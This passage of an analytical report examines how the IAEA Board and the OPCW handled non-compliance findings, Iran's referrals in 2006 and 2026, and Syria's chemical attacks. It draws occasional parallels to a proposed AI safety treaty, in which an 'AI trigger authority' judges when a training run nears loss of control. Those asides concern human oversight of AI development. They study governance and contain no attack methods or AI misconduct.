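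The rules also lack a procedure for declaring that a state has returned to compliance. The Security Council closed the IAEA's special mandate in Iraq in 2007 without making such a declaration. Two years later the agency's legal adviser, Laura Rockwood, told American officials that the secretariat had no doubt that Iraq was complying but had no set procedure for saying so. The Director General eventually wrote a letter praising Iraq's co-operation, and in December 2010 the Council lifted the remaining sanctions related to weapons of mass destruction.

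### Eight cases

By 2015 the secretariat had reported eight states to the Board for violating their safeguards agreements. The Board found six of them in non-compliance.

| State | Conduct | Secretariat's wording | Board's act | Vote (for, against, abstaining) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Secret nuclear weapons programme | "not been in compliance" | Determination and referral | 31, 1, 3 |
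| Romania, 1992 | Separation of about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985, under the previous regime | "non-compliance", in an oral report | Chair's statement noting non-compliance; referral "for information purposes" | No vote |
| North Korea, 1993 | Incomplete account of its plutonium; refusal of a special inspection | "non-compliance" | Determination and referral | 28, 2, 4 |
| Libya, 2004 | More than a decade of secret enrichment work; possession of weapon designs | "in breach of its obligation to comply" | Determination; referral "for information purposes only" | None recorded |
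| South Korea, 2004 | Small experiments in enrichment, conversion and plutonium separation | "failures", "a matter of serious concern" | Chair's conclusion, without determination or referral | No vote |
| Egypt, 2005 | Undeclared uranium, thorium, experiments and facilities | "repeated failures", "a matter of concern" | Chair's conclusion, without determination or referral | No vote |
| Iran, 2005 | 18 years of undeclared enrichment work; conversion and plutonium experiments | "breaches of its obligation to comply" | Determination; referral in 2006 | 22, 1, 12 |
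| Syria, 2011 | Construction of an undeclared reactor; refusal of access | "very likely a nuclear reactor" | Determination and referral | 17, 6, 11 |

Iraq, North Korea and Libya are the easy cases, since each had a hidden programme with a weapons purpose. Iran's programme was comparable in length and secrecy, but its purpose was still in dispute. In his comparison of the seven cases before Syria, Carlson marks evidence of diversion or a weapons purpose as "yes" for the first four states that the Board found in non-compliance and "under investigation" for Iran.

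In Syria's case, the Board had to decide how much proof it needed to find non-compliance. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, and the following spring the United States gave the IAEA information suggesting that it had been a nuclear reactor. By the time inspectors arrived in June 2008, Syria had razed the site and put up a new building. The inspectors' samples contained particles of processed uranium, which Syria said came from Israeli bombs. Syria maintained that the destroyed building had been military and had no nuclear use, and it refused to let the inspectors return.

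Some Western governments wanted the agency to demand a special inspection in Syria. ElBaradei saw no legal basis for one, which Findlay finds odd given the evidence. After Yukiya Amano succeeded ElBaradei, an adviser to Britain's Gordon Brown warned Amano that he could not "slay too many dragons at once", according to a US cable that Findlay cites. The adviser was referring to Iran as well as Syria, so the Iran case may have delayed action on Syria.

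In May 2011 Amano told the Board that, in the agency's best assessment, the building was "very likely a nuclear reactor" that Syria should have declared. Sixteen days later the Board found Syria in non-compliance. Yousry Abushady, an experienced inspector who did not work on Syria, had argued that a reactor there was impossible. His superiors heard him out and overruled him, and he says he resigned in protest. Bruno Pellaud, a former head of safeguards, thought the agency should have demanded a special inspection first, because a refusal would have given the referral more substance. An AI trigger authority would often have to act on this kind of evidence, because it must judge that loss of control is close before it happens.

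The votes in favour fell from 31 to 17 over these cases, which Findlay treats as stark evidence that the Board has become more politicised. But four votes are a small sample, and the cases also got harder. The Board judged Iraq after it had lost a war, and Syria on the basis of a probability. Still, fewer than half of the Board's 35 members voted for the Syrian determination, and by 2015 the Security Council had not acted on it.

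### Iran's charge of selective judgement

Four days after the 2005 vote, Iran's foreign ministry denounced a "nuclear double-standard and apartheid approach" and called the allegation of non-compliance "purely political and without any legal foundation". Iran also wrote to the Director General about the resolution, and the IAEA (2005) circulated the letter to its members in November as INFCIRC/661. Iranian officials later said that the referral contradicted the agency's practice and that the inspectors had never concluded there was any non-compliance.

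The argument is that the Board's determination must have been political, because the Board should treat similar breaches alike but had let other states off for breaches like Iran's, Iran had already corrected its breaches, and the inspectors had not reported non-compliance.

The dispute is about whether Iran's breaches were similar to those of other states. Hardly anyone disputes that similar breaches deserve similar treatment. Carlson defends the Board's right to use its judgement but also writes that "consistency and predictability are essential" if its decisions are to be credible.

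South Korea is the best example for the argument that Iran was judged by a different standard, because both countries had hidden enrichment and plutonium work. In August 2004, South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at its atomic research institute had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium with lasers in 2000. Inspectors then learned of undeclared uranium conversion in the 1980s, work on separating plutonium in the early 1980s, and another enrichment experiment between 1979 and 1981.

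South Korea said its government had neither known about nor authorised the experiments. The Board welcomed its co-operation, noted that the quantities were not significant, and took no further action. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance*, Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the safeguards department at the time, calls this an "unfortunate precedent". According to Findlay, Goldschmidt also points out that South Korea had refused to acknowledge the plutonium work in 1999 and refused requests to visit its laser centre in 2002 and 2003. Carlson told Findlay that one South Korean refusal was legally defensible, because the country had not yet ratified its Additional Protocol, but looked suspicious.

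Egypt had failed to declare 67 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kilograms of uranium metal and some fuel rods enriched to 10 per cent. Between 1990 and 2003 its scientists also irradiated uranium and thorium and dissolved them in undeclared laboratories. Egypt said it had been unclear about its obligations, and the Board seems to have given weight to the scientists having published some of the work. Goldschmidt rejects this excuse because it would let any state with a secret programme publish something and call the rest an oversight.

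Iran's undeclared experiments used about 400 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride and 30 kilograms of uranium metal. These are six and ten times the Egyptian amounts, respectively, but Goldschmidt notes that they could also be called small. The amounts alone do not explain why the Board treated the two countries differently.

Iran's concealment and ambition better explain why it was treated differently. Iran had covered up its centrifuge tests with a false story and was building a commercial enrichment plant. South Korea and Egypt had nothing on that scale. Carlson finds that Iran intended to scale up and obstructed inspectors, and finds neither in the other two cases. Even Goldschmidt, who thinks all three were in non-compliance, writes that South Korea and Egypt showed no sign of military involvement or of a systematic effort to evade safeguards. These differences are a good reason to have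 worried more about Iran and handled its case more severely, but a weaker reason for saying that the other two had not broken their agreements seriously enough to count as non-compliant.

Romania's case weakens this reply. Its old regime had separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium. Hans Blix, then Director General, told the Board that the safeguards system "was not designed to detect deviations involving very small quantities", but that states still had to keep their agreements scrupulously. The Board recorded non-compliance and informed the Security Council. By Blix's reasoning, South Korea and Egypt were in non-compliance too. Carlson says Romania had a planned programme with possible weapons-related elements, which would make its case more serious, but Findlay's account of Blix's report mentions only the plutonium.

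The politics of the two cases were very different. Romania's new government had asked for the inspection itself. ElBaradei later wrote that its aim was to discredit the dictator it had replaced, and the finding embarrassed nobody still in power. South Korea, an American ally and a member of the talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, lobbied hard in Washington to avoid being put in the same category as Iran and North Korea. At the Board in November 2004, the US ambassador argued that South Korea's violations were not worth reporting to the Security Council, while the United States was pressing to refer Iran. ElBaradei took this as proof that he had been right to resist automatic referral.

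The American official John Bolton disagreed and suggested reporting South Korea, which would at least have been consistent. Others suspected he wanted a precedent to use against Iran.

The charge of inconsistency is sound, and politics probably explains part of it. But the Board did not act unusually fast against Iran. It acted on North Korea a day after the Director General's formal report and on Libya within three weeks, but took 22 months to act on Iran. When the Board made no non-compliance finding against South Korea in November 2004, it had already held off on one against Iran for a year, despite Iran's much worse record.

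### Whether correcting a breach cancels it

The Iranian ministry also argued that ElBaradei's report of September 2005 confirmed that Iran had resolved its failures and had not diverted anything. Inspectors had accounted for the material that Iran declared, which was a point in its favour. But they could not yet rule out undeclared material, and Carlson argues that failing to declare material can itself be diversion. In his view, if the Board finds that a state deliberately left material undeclared, it should presume that the material was not for peaceful use until the state shows otherwise.

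The Board's practice does not support the idea that correcting a breach erases it. Romania had already corrected its breach when the Board recorded its non-compliance, and Libya was giving up its whole programme. The Board rewarded both states' co-operation with softer consequences, reporting their cases to the Security Council "for information". Libya then gained better relations with the United States and a nuclear agreement with France. Because South Korea and Egypt co-operated, the Board did not find them non-compliant at all.

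Iran could reasonably complain that the Board had used co-operation in two different ways. If its members had followed the Romanian example of 1992, they could have found Iran in non-compliance in 2003 and informed the Security Council without asking it to act. Goldschmidt proposes treating South Korea and Egypt the same way retroactively, with resolutions that name their non-compliance, commend their co-operation and go to the Council for information only. This would remove the double standard by extending the finding to both states while leaving Iran's in place.

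Some lawyers outside Iran have made related criticisms. *2015 IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report* (2016), a post on Arms Control Law, the blog where the legal scholar Daniel Joyner writes, accuses the agency of singling out Iran "for the discriminatory application of compliance standards." The complaint concerns the agency's annual conclusions about states, a decade after the determination. Iran had objected in 2010 that the agency's conclusions about it were worded unusually, and Amano replied that the agency had used many formulations and had no standard one. His answer is accurate, but it is unlikely to reassure a state that suspects it is being singled out.

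A second objection is that a state can break its safeguards agreement without automatically breaking the NPT. Arms Control Law's *Does Noncompliance with a CSA Per Se Constitute Breach of the NPT?* (2013) argues that the treaty obliges a state to conclude a safeguards agreement, and that the legal relationship between the treaty and the IAEA goes no further. Carlson disagrees and treats non-compliance with the agreement as a violation of Article III of the treaty. The dispute matters for what other governments may do in response, but it does not affect the 2005 determination, which concerned Iran's safeguards agreement. The same post accepts that the IAEA has the authority to determine non-compliance with such agreements.

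### Who should use the word

Iran's remaining argument was that the inspectors had never reported non-compliance. They had avoided the word, but ElBaradei's February 2004 report on Libya used almost the same language as his report on Iran, and the Board found Libya in non-compliance a few weeks later. By September 2005, Iran could not claim that the Board needed the secretariat to use the word first. The agency's lawyers had also advised ElBaradei that "non-compliance", "breach" and "failure to comply" meant the same thing, and that he could use any of them.

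Rockwood told Findlay that the question had not come up before because the Board had broadly agreed on Iraq, Romania and North Korea that non-compliance had occurred and that the Security Council should know. On Iran the members were split, and Heinonen recalls that some of them pressed the secretariat to leave out the word "non-compliance". ElBaradei wrote that he did not want to prejudice the Board. He also feared that Iran would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as North Korea had just done, and his sympathisers say he wanted to give diplomacy more time.

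Carlson thinks the secretariat should say in its report whether it thinks the facts amount to non-compliance, because the Statute gives inspectors the job of deciding whether a state complies. The Board can then agree or disagree. Australia took a similar view in 2003 and saw the secretariat's silence on whether Iran was in non-compliance as a political judgement in what should have been a technical report. Findlay prefers that the secretariat describe the facts accurately and stop there. He argues that this protects its neutrality and makes the governments on the Board take responsibility for the verdict.

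The record partly supports Findlay, since the Board found Libya, Iran and Syria in non-compliance without the secretariat having used the word. But the secretariat did more than report facts. It wrote of "breaches" for Libya and Iran but only of "failures" for South Korea and Egypt, and of these four states the Board found only Libya and Iran in non-compliance. The secretariat had apparently sorted the cases by seriousness before the Board saw them, without publishing its criteria. Carlson's approach would at least make that judgement public.

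The agency was cautious even about using the word "violation". At a briefing in 2010, Board members asked whether Syria's refusal of an inspection at a declared reactor violated its safeguards agreement. The agency's new legal adviser said that a flat refusal would "not be consistent with safeguards obligations". According to the leaked American account, colleagues in the room heard him start to say "violation" and stop. Heinonen, by then head of safeguards, said privately that he would have called it non-compliance.

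ElBaradei and Amano could choose their words this carefully because their reports had no consequences until the Board acted on them. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, consequences would follow directly from the AI safety institutes' judgement, so governments would press the institutes over that judgement as they pressed the IAEA over one word.

Goldschmidt proposes that any special report on a single state count as a report of non-compliance unless the secretariat states in writing that it is not one. The Board could still decide that the circumstances did not warrant a formal finding. He acknowledges that the secretariat might start hiding awkward cases in its confidential annual safeguards report, but thinks the risk is very low because a cover-up could ruin the agency's credibility.

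Egypt's case gives some reason to doubt that Iran was judged by the same standard as other states. In 2007 and 2008, inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Egypt. When an IAEA official mentioned the discovery in a speech, Egypt accused the agency of incompetence or ill intent, and ElBaradei threatened to give the Board a detailed account of Egypt's earlier failings. Egypt sent a conciliatory letter within days. The agency never gave the Board a special report on the particles, but included them in a one-page section of its annual report for 2008. Two years later, according to Heinonen, the agency had still not determined their source.

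## What followed from the referral between 2006 and 2026?

The Security Council imposed four rounds of sanctions on Iran in the four years after the 2006 referral, and lifted them under a nuclear deal agreed in 2015. The IAEA's Board of Governors then closed its inquiry into Iran's past weapons work, although the secretariat had just concluded that the work took place. Ten years later the Board found Iran in non-compliance again. The Board took another fifteen months to report Iran to the Security Council, where Russia and China opposed any new measures. By then, two rounds of military strikes had hit Iran's nuclear sites, and inspectors had lost nearly all access.

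### Demands and sanctions, 2006 to 2010

The Council waited until after the Board's March 2006 meeting, as its permanent members had agreed. On 29 March it issued a statement calling on Iran to take the steps the Board had listed. The statement was not binding, and in April Iran announced that it had enriched uranium to the level power reactors use.

On 31 July 2006 the Security Council adopted resolution 1696, which demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment and reprocessing work within a month. Only Qatar voted against it. The IAEA Board had treated suspension as a voluntary way to build confidence, but the resolution made it a legal duty. The Council could do this because it can bind states in matters of peace and security whether or not they have broken a treaty. Iran rejected the demand and maintained that the Council could not forbid what the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows. Iran's past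 breaches had led to the referral, but the main dispute in the Council was about enrichment, which the safeguards agreement permitted.

Iran kept enriching uranium, and on 23 December 2006 the Council unanimously adopted its first sanctions, in resolution 1737. The resolution barred states from supplying equipment for Iran's enrichment, reprocessing, heavy water and missile programmes, and froze the assets of listed people and companies. The Council added measures in March 2007, March 2008 and June 2010. Russia and China voted for all four rounds but softened them in negotiation. The first round, for example, exempted equipment for the Bushehr power plant, which Russia was building.

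The sanctions did not stop the programme. Iran was running a single chain of 164 centrifuges in the spring of 2006 and had installed about 19,000 machines by late 2013. The UN measures' contribution to the later deal is hard to judge, since American and European restrictions on Iran's oil and banks did most of the economic damage. The Council's resolutions probably made it easier for other governments to go along with those restrictions.

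After the referral, inspectors could still visit Iran's declared plants and measure the material there, but they had lost the wider access of the Additional Protocol. In March 2007, after the second round of sanctions, Iran also stopped applying modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to hand over design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. In September 2009, Iran disclosed that it was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, days before Western leaders announced that they knew about it.

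### The closed inquiry of December 2015

In July 2015 Iran reached a nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany and the European Union. Iran agreed to remove about two thirds of its installed centrifuges, keep no more than 300 kilograms of low enriched uranium, disable the core of the Arak reactor and apply the Additional Protocol again. The Council lifted its sanctions in January 2016, once inspectors had confirmed the main steps, but kept a procedure for restoring them.

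The deal also had to address the alleged weapons work. Yukiya Amano, then Director General, had set out the evidence, which covered detonators, explosive tests and computer models, in a long annex to his November 2011 report. On the day of the deal, he and Iran signed a "road-map" under which Iran would answer the agency's questions by October. In paragraph 14 of the deal, the six governments promised to put a resolution to the Board "with a view to closing the issue", almost five months before Amano reported his conclusions.

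In his final assessment, dated 2 December 2015, Amano concluded that, despite Iran's denials, the country had carried out a co-ordinated effort before the end of 2003 that was relevant to developing a nuclear explosive, and that some activities continued later. The work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring certain skills, and he had no credible indications of such activities after 2009. He also rejected Iran's explanation of a building at the Parchin military site. Iran had altered the site extensively after inspectors asked to see it, and Amano wrote that this had seriously undermined the agency's ability to verify what happened there.

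On 15 December the Board noted by consensus that Iran had carried out the road-map on schedule and that this closed its consideration of the matter. To meet the schedule, Iran had to supply its answers by the agreed dates, but the Board did not require them to be true.

The Board let Amano's conclusion stand but diluted it by attaching no consequence. Its members had agreed to this in advance, which made the investigation look like a formality and gave Iran little reason to confess. But they got a lot in return. Iran shipped more than ten tonnes of low enriched uranium to Russia that same month, which its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had said it would not do until the agency closed the file. The uranium stockpile and the centrifuges were a present danger, while most of the work under investigation had ended twelve years earlier. Nobody asked Amano to change his conclusion, so the public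 record stayed accurate.

The trade was reasonable given what governments knew in 2015, but closing the file entirely was probably a mistake. The secretariat later concluded that Iran had kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from the old programme at Turquzabad, in Tehran, from 2009 until 2018, so it was there when the Board closed the inquiry. When inspectors asked about undeclared locations in 2019 and 2020, Iran at first said it did not have to answer allegations about past activities. The Board could have shelved the weapons questions while stating explicitly that Iran still had to account for all its material.

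Under MIRI's earlier draft treaty, governments could not close an AI case this way, because a pause lasts until the agency considers the run safe.

### The determination of June 2025

The United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year. By mid-2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. If enriched further, that would be enough for ten weapons by an IAEA measure, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

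The legal case, however, again concerned old material. Rafael Grossi, Director General since 2019, sent the Board a comprehensive assessment on 31 May 2025. According to a summary of IAEA report GOV/2025/25, Iran had given no technically credible explanation for undeclared material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. Grossi concluded that the three sites had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. He could not tell whether Iran had used up the material, mixed it with declared stocks or still kept it outside safeguards.

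The Board voted on 12 June. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reports that 19 countries voted in favour, three (China, Russia and Burkina Faso) voted against and 11 abstained. Paraguay and Venezuela did not vote.

The IAEA Board used every legal route available to it in resolution GOV/2025/38 of 12 June 2025. It found that Iran's failures since 2019 to co-operate over undeclared material and activities constituted non-compliance under Article XII.C of the Statute. It also found that the agency was "not able to verify" that Iran had diverted nothing to weapons, the separate ground that John Carlson had recommended for unclear cases. Finally, it found that the agency's inability to provide assurance that the programme was peaceful raised questions for the Security Council.

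The Board mentioned the 60 per cent uranium only in the preamble. As in 2005, governments declared a breach over something other than what worried them most. The Board also delayed the referral as it had before, promising to address "the timing and content of the report" to the Security Council later. Iran could still avoid a referral if it produced credible explanations and gave inspectors access.

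### The attack and the charge of pretext

Israel began bombing Iran the next day, 13 June. The United States joined on 22 June, striking Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The fighting lasted twelve days in total.

During the bombing, Grossi told CNN that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon. His report of 31 May had also stated that the agency had no credible indications of a current undeclared programme like the old one. Both statements were compatible with the determination, which concerned missing explanations and missing material. But Grossi had also warned that he could not assure anyone that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful, and governments could quote whichever statement suited them. ElBaradei's remark in 2003 that there was "no evidence" of a weapons programme had been just as easy to quote selectively.

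Esmaeil Baghaei, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, replied that Grossi's clarification came too late. He accused Grossi of obscuring the truth in a biased report that Western governments used to obtain the resolution and Israel then used as a pretext for war.

There is little evidence that the determination caused the attack, although the timing makes the charge understandable. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, said on 13 June that he had ordered preparations in November 2024 and originally planned to strike in April. The determination more plausibly made the attack easier to justify. Grossi could have given his statement about weapons more prominence before the vote, though this would hardly have stopped a government that had been preparing for months. An AI trigger authority would face a similar danger if it announced that one country's training run was close to loss of control,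 because a rival might use the announcement to justify sabotage or force.

The agency lost its access because of the strikes. Iran suspended co-operation in late June under a new law, citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks and concerns about safety, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The suspension was to last until Iran's Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met, according to the IAEA report GOV/2025/53. The report also cites resolutions of the agency's General Conference under which an armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates international law and the IAEA Statute. Iran had a fair complaint about the attacks, but its safeguards agreement does not allow it to suspend inspections on its own authority.

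### Fifteen months of postponement

The Board repeatedly put off the referral. It took no action in September 2025, the month when, according to Western governments, the old UN sanctions returned. On 20 November 2025 it passed a resolution that recalled the June finding and required regular reports from Grossi. Iran responded by formally cancelling an agreement on how inspections of the bombed sites could resume (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). The Board met again in March 2026 and still did not refer the case.

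Another war began on 28 February 2026, when Israel and the United States attacked Iran and again hit nuclear facilities. In July Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's head of political affairs, warned the Security Council of a "lost continuity of knowledge" about Iran's nuclear programme, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Inspectors track nuclear material from one check to the next, so after a long gap they have to reconstruct what happened to it from records and measurements, and may never fully succeed.

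The Board passed another resolution on 10 June 2026, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions. The Associated Press's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) reports that American aircraft had bombed Iran early that day. The United States was one of the resolution's four sponsors.

Some accounts treat the June 2026 vote as the one that put Iran in non-compliance. Davenport and Rostampour's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says the Board found Iran in non-compliance that month for refusing access to bombed sites. IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) describes findings in both June 2025 and June 2026.

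The IAEA Board made only one determination of non-compliance in 2025 and 2026. On 12 June 2025 it wrote that it "finds" that Iran's failures constitute non-compliance. In its resolution of 10 June 2026 (GOV/2026/40), it only "recalls" this, citing the same report of May 2025. The confusion over whether there was a second determination probably comes from the next paragraph of the 2026 resolution, where the Board regrets that Iran has failed "to remedy its non-compliance" and includes the refusal of access since the strikes. This comes close to widening the original breach, but the Board never formally found that the breach had widened.

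In September 2026, Baghaei denied that Iran had been non-compliant and argued that the so-called violations resulted from the American and Israeli attacks. The attacks cannot explain the Board's determination, which was made the day before the first attack and concerned conduct going back to 2019. His argument is a much better answer to the complaint about access to the ruins.

### The referral of 9 September 2026

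The sponsors presented the referral as overdue. In a joint statement, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States told the Board that it had a "mandatory obligation" to report its finding and had kept deferring the report to give Iran time. They said Iran had used the latest three months to block all inspection work in the country. The sponsors had helped to write these deferrals, so they were partly criticising their own policy. Article XII.C again did not prevent a long delay.

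The Board adopted resolution GOV/2026/61 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against, and one member could not vote because it was behind on its payments (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*). Support had grown by two votes since June. FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026) cannot be right that the threshold was two thirds of the 35 members, because the resolution would then have needed 24 votes and failed.

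The Board asked Grossi to send the new resolution, the resolutions of June 2025 and June 2026, and his latest report to the Security Council and the General Assembly. IntelliNews notes that the Board also backed a diplomatic settlement and that the referral itself imposes no sanctions.

Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, called the resolution a "political tool" that ruined confidence in the agency's impartiality. Davenport and Rostampour report that he also said safe access to the bombed facilities was "materially impossible". The United States had destroyed five Iranian oil tankers that week, so his concern about safety was reasonable. But Iran had also failed to provide updated reports on its nuclear material, which does not require anyone to enter a damaged building. Iran may fear that its enemies would use such reports to choose targets. That would be an understandable reason to withhold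 them, but the agency cannot verify Iran's stockpile without them.

### The Security Council's response

On the day of the vote, Russia and China joined Iran in stating that the referral "lacks a legal basis". The next day, Russia and China opposed a Western effort to revive the Council's committee on Iran sanctions, as Massoud (2026) reports in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*.

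On 17 September Russia and China vetoed a US draft to extend the mandate of the expert panel that monitors the Iran sanctions. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reports 11 votes in favour and two abstentions. The draft concerned the older sanctions and did not respond directly to the referral, but the veto showed that any new measure would fail.

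Russia makes the legal argument that the resolution endorsing the 2015 deal expired in October 2025, and that the Council's consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue ended with it. The UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* records China urging the Council to respect that end date, and Britain replying that it, France and Germany had properly restored the sanctions before then. Council members therefore disagreed about whether Iran's nuclear programme was still on their agenda when the 2026 referral arrived.

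The Council met on the referral on 27 October. Grossi asked Iran for access "without any further delay" and said Iran was legally obliged to grant it, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Russia rejected the legality of the meeting, according to Press TV's *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026). The meeting gave Grossi a larger audience but led to no new sanctions.

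Grossi then made a smaller request, encouraging Iran in a report of 13 November to consider "incremental steps" towards inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The same day, Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that Iran had told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under military threat. At the Board on 19 November, the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Najafi replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

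### Why the two referrals turned out so differently

| | 2005–2006 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Determination (for, against, abstaining) | 24 September 2005: 22, 1, 12 | 12 June 2025: 19, 3, 11 |
| Referral (for, against, abstaining) | 4 February 2006: 27, 3, 5 | 9 September 2026: 23, 3, 8 |
| Time between them | Four months | Fifteen months |
| Russia and China on referral | In favour | Against |
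| Security Council | Binding demand in July 2006, sanctions in December | Meeting in October 2026, no new sanctions |
| Inspections afterwards | Declared plants and material | Almost entirely limited to Bushehr |

In 2006 Russia and China could support the referral without giving up much, since they could soften whatever the Council did next. Iran had also embarrassed them by removing the seals at Natanz while Russia was offering it a compromise. The UN had not yet imposed sanctions on Iran, so voting for referral did not commit any state to enforcing them.

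In 2026 a vote for referral would have undercut their legal position that the Council had finished dealing with Iran. The Western governments wanted the Council to enforce the restored sanctions. Of the four states asking them to vote for referral, the United States had left the deal in 2018 and was now at war with Iran, and Britain, France and Germany had triggered the return of the sanctions.

Russia and China had voted against every critical Board resolution on Iran since June 2020, five years before the first strikes, so the war alone does not explain their opposition. The timing suggests the collapse of the 2015 deal mattered more, at least at first. Their interests had also changed. Russia later used Iranian drones in Ukraine, and China had become the main buyer of Iranian oil. By 2026 neither had much reason to manage the Iran problem with Washington, which both had wanted to do in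 2006.

The evidence for non-compliance was not obviously weaker in 2025 than in 2003. In both cases the secretariat documented undeclared material and concealment. Iran admitted most of the facts in 2003 but insisted in 2025 that it had declared everything. Its admission made the first determination harder to dispute, but a similar admission would probably not have won over Russia and China in 2026.

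The referrals also affected inspections differently. Iran responded to the 2006 referral by ending its voluntary co-operation, which reduced inspectors' access. In 2026 Iran had little co-operation left to withdraw. The strikes and Iran's response to them had already stopped most inspections, and in the following quarter inspectors visited only the undamaged plant at Bushehr, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

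Grossi told the Security Council in October that there was no evidence Iran had repaired the sites damaged in 2025 and 2026, as Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) reports. The enriched uranium is harder to locate from outside. The agency believes more than 200 kilograms of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent remain at one site, but no inspector has been able to check since June 2025.

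## How did the OPCW gain the power to name attackers in Syria?

In Iran's case, Russia and China used their power in the Security Council to block the consequences of a finding. In Syria's case, Russia intervened at the earlier stage of investigation. In November 2017 it used its veto to shut down the body that the Council had created to identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. Seven months later, 82 members of the OPCW voted to give that task to the organisation's own staff, in a forum where no state has a veto. Russia called the decision illegal. The text of the Chemical Weapons Convention supports the decision better than it supports Russia's objection, though less clearly than the decision's supporters claimed.

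### Investigators who could not name anyone

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States and Russia had pressed it to join, and Western governments were threatening military strikes. Other states then removed and destroyed around 1,300 tons of Syrian chemical agents (Meier 2018, *Chemical Weapons Attacks*), but chemical attacks continued.

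In April 2014 Ahmet Üzümcü, then the OPCW's Director-General, set up a Fact-Finding Mission. It could establish whether someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and which chemical it was, but not who had done it. al-bab's *Denying the Obvious* traces this limit to UN investigations in the 1980s. The Mission worked under an agreement between Üzümcü and the Syrian government, which would probably not have agreed to an inquiry into its own guilt. Despite the narrow mandate, the Syrian government and its defenders routinely disputed the 17 reports the Mission issued between June 2014 and March 2019.

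The Security Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW on 7 August 2015. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2017) credits the vote largely to negotiations between the United States and Russia. Once the Fact-Finding Mission had established that an attack took place, the Mechanism was to identify those responsible "to the greatest extent feasible". The Security Council also ordered Syria, and all parties in Syria, to give the Mechanism access to places, people and materials, an order the OPCW cannot issue itself.

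### Whom the Mechanism named

The Mechanism named an attacker in six incidents. It held the Syrian armed forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the Syrian state for the use of sarin at Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. It attributed two attacks to Islamic State, at Marea in August 2015 and at Umm Hawsh in September 2016. These two findings are only weak evidence against the charge that the Mechanism was biased, because no government on the Security Council was defending Islamic State.

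About 100 people died at Khan Shaykhun. The Mechanism stated in its report of 26 October 2017 that it was "confident that the Syrian Arab Republic is responsible", as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Syria Chemical Findings Demand Accountability* (2017). Edmond Mulet, its head, explained the reasoning to the Security Council on 7 November, according to the United Nations' *Government, 'Islamic State' Known to Have Used Gas in Syria*. His staff had compared eight scenarios, including one in which someone staged the attack to incriminate the government. Syrian aircraft had been in the immediate vicinity at the time. Experts thought an aerial bomb had most likely made the crater. Laboratory work found chemical markers indicating that the sarin was very likely made with a precursor from Syria's original stockpile.

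Mulet admitted that the evidence was incomplete. The Mechanism could not say what type of aircraft had dropped the bomb, or whether it had taken off from the Al-Shayrat air base. Its staff considered Khan Shaykhun too dangerous to visit. They visited the air base but took no samples, because it covers about ten square kilometres and they had no information on where to look.

Russia objected that the Mechanism had worked remotely, had not preserved a chain of custody for its samples and had used phrases like "most likely". Syria's delegate counted 32 uses of "likely" and "unlikely" in the report, and said that any advanced country could have made the precursor. That is possible, but anyone trying to frame Syria would have had to reproduce Syria's chemistry and then release a large amount of sarin just when Syrian aircraft were nearby.

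The doubts of Ethiopia and Kazakhstan deserve more attention because both wanted the Mechanism to continue. Ethiopia's delegate said that in its own report the Mechanism had admitted irregularities, and he found it hard to see how it could be so confident. Kazakhstan's delegate was not convinced by the conclusion about Syrian aircraft.

### Three vetoes in a month

Russia first vetoed the renewal of the Joint Investigative Mechanism two days before the Khan Shaykhun report came out, so the report cannot have been its only reason. On 24 October 2017 the United States put a one-year renewal to the vote. Russia proposed waiting until 7 November so that the Security Council could read the report first, and vetoed the draft when that proposal failed. The vote was 11 in favour and 2 against, with 2 abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*).

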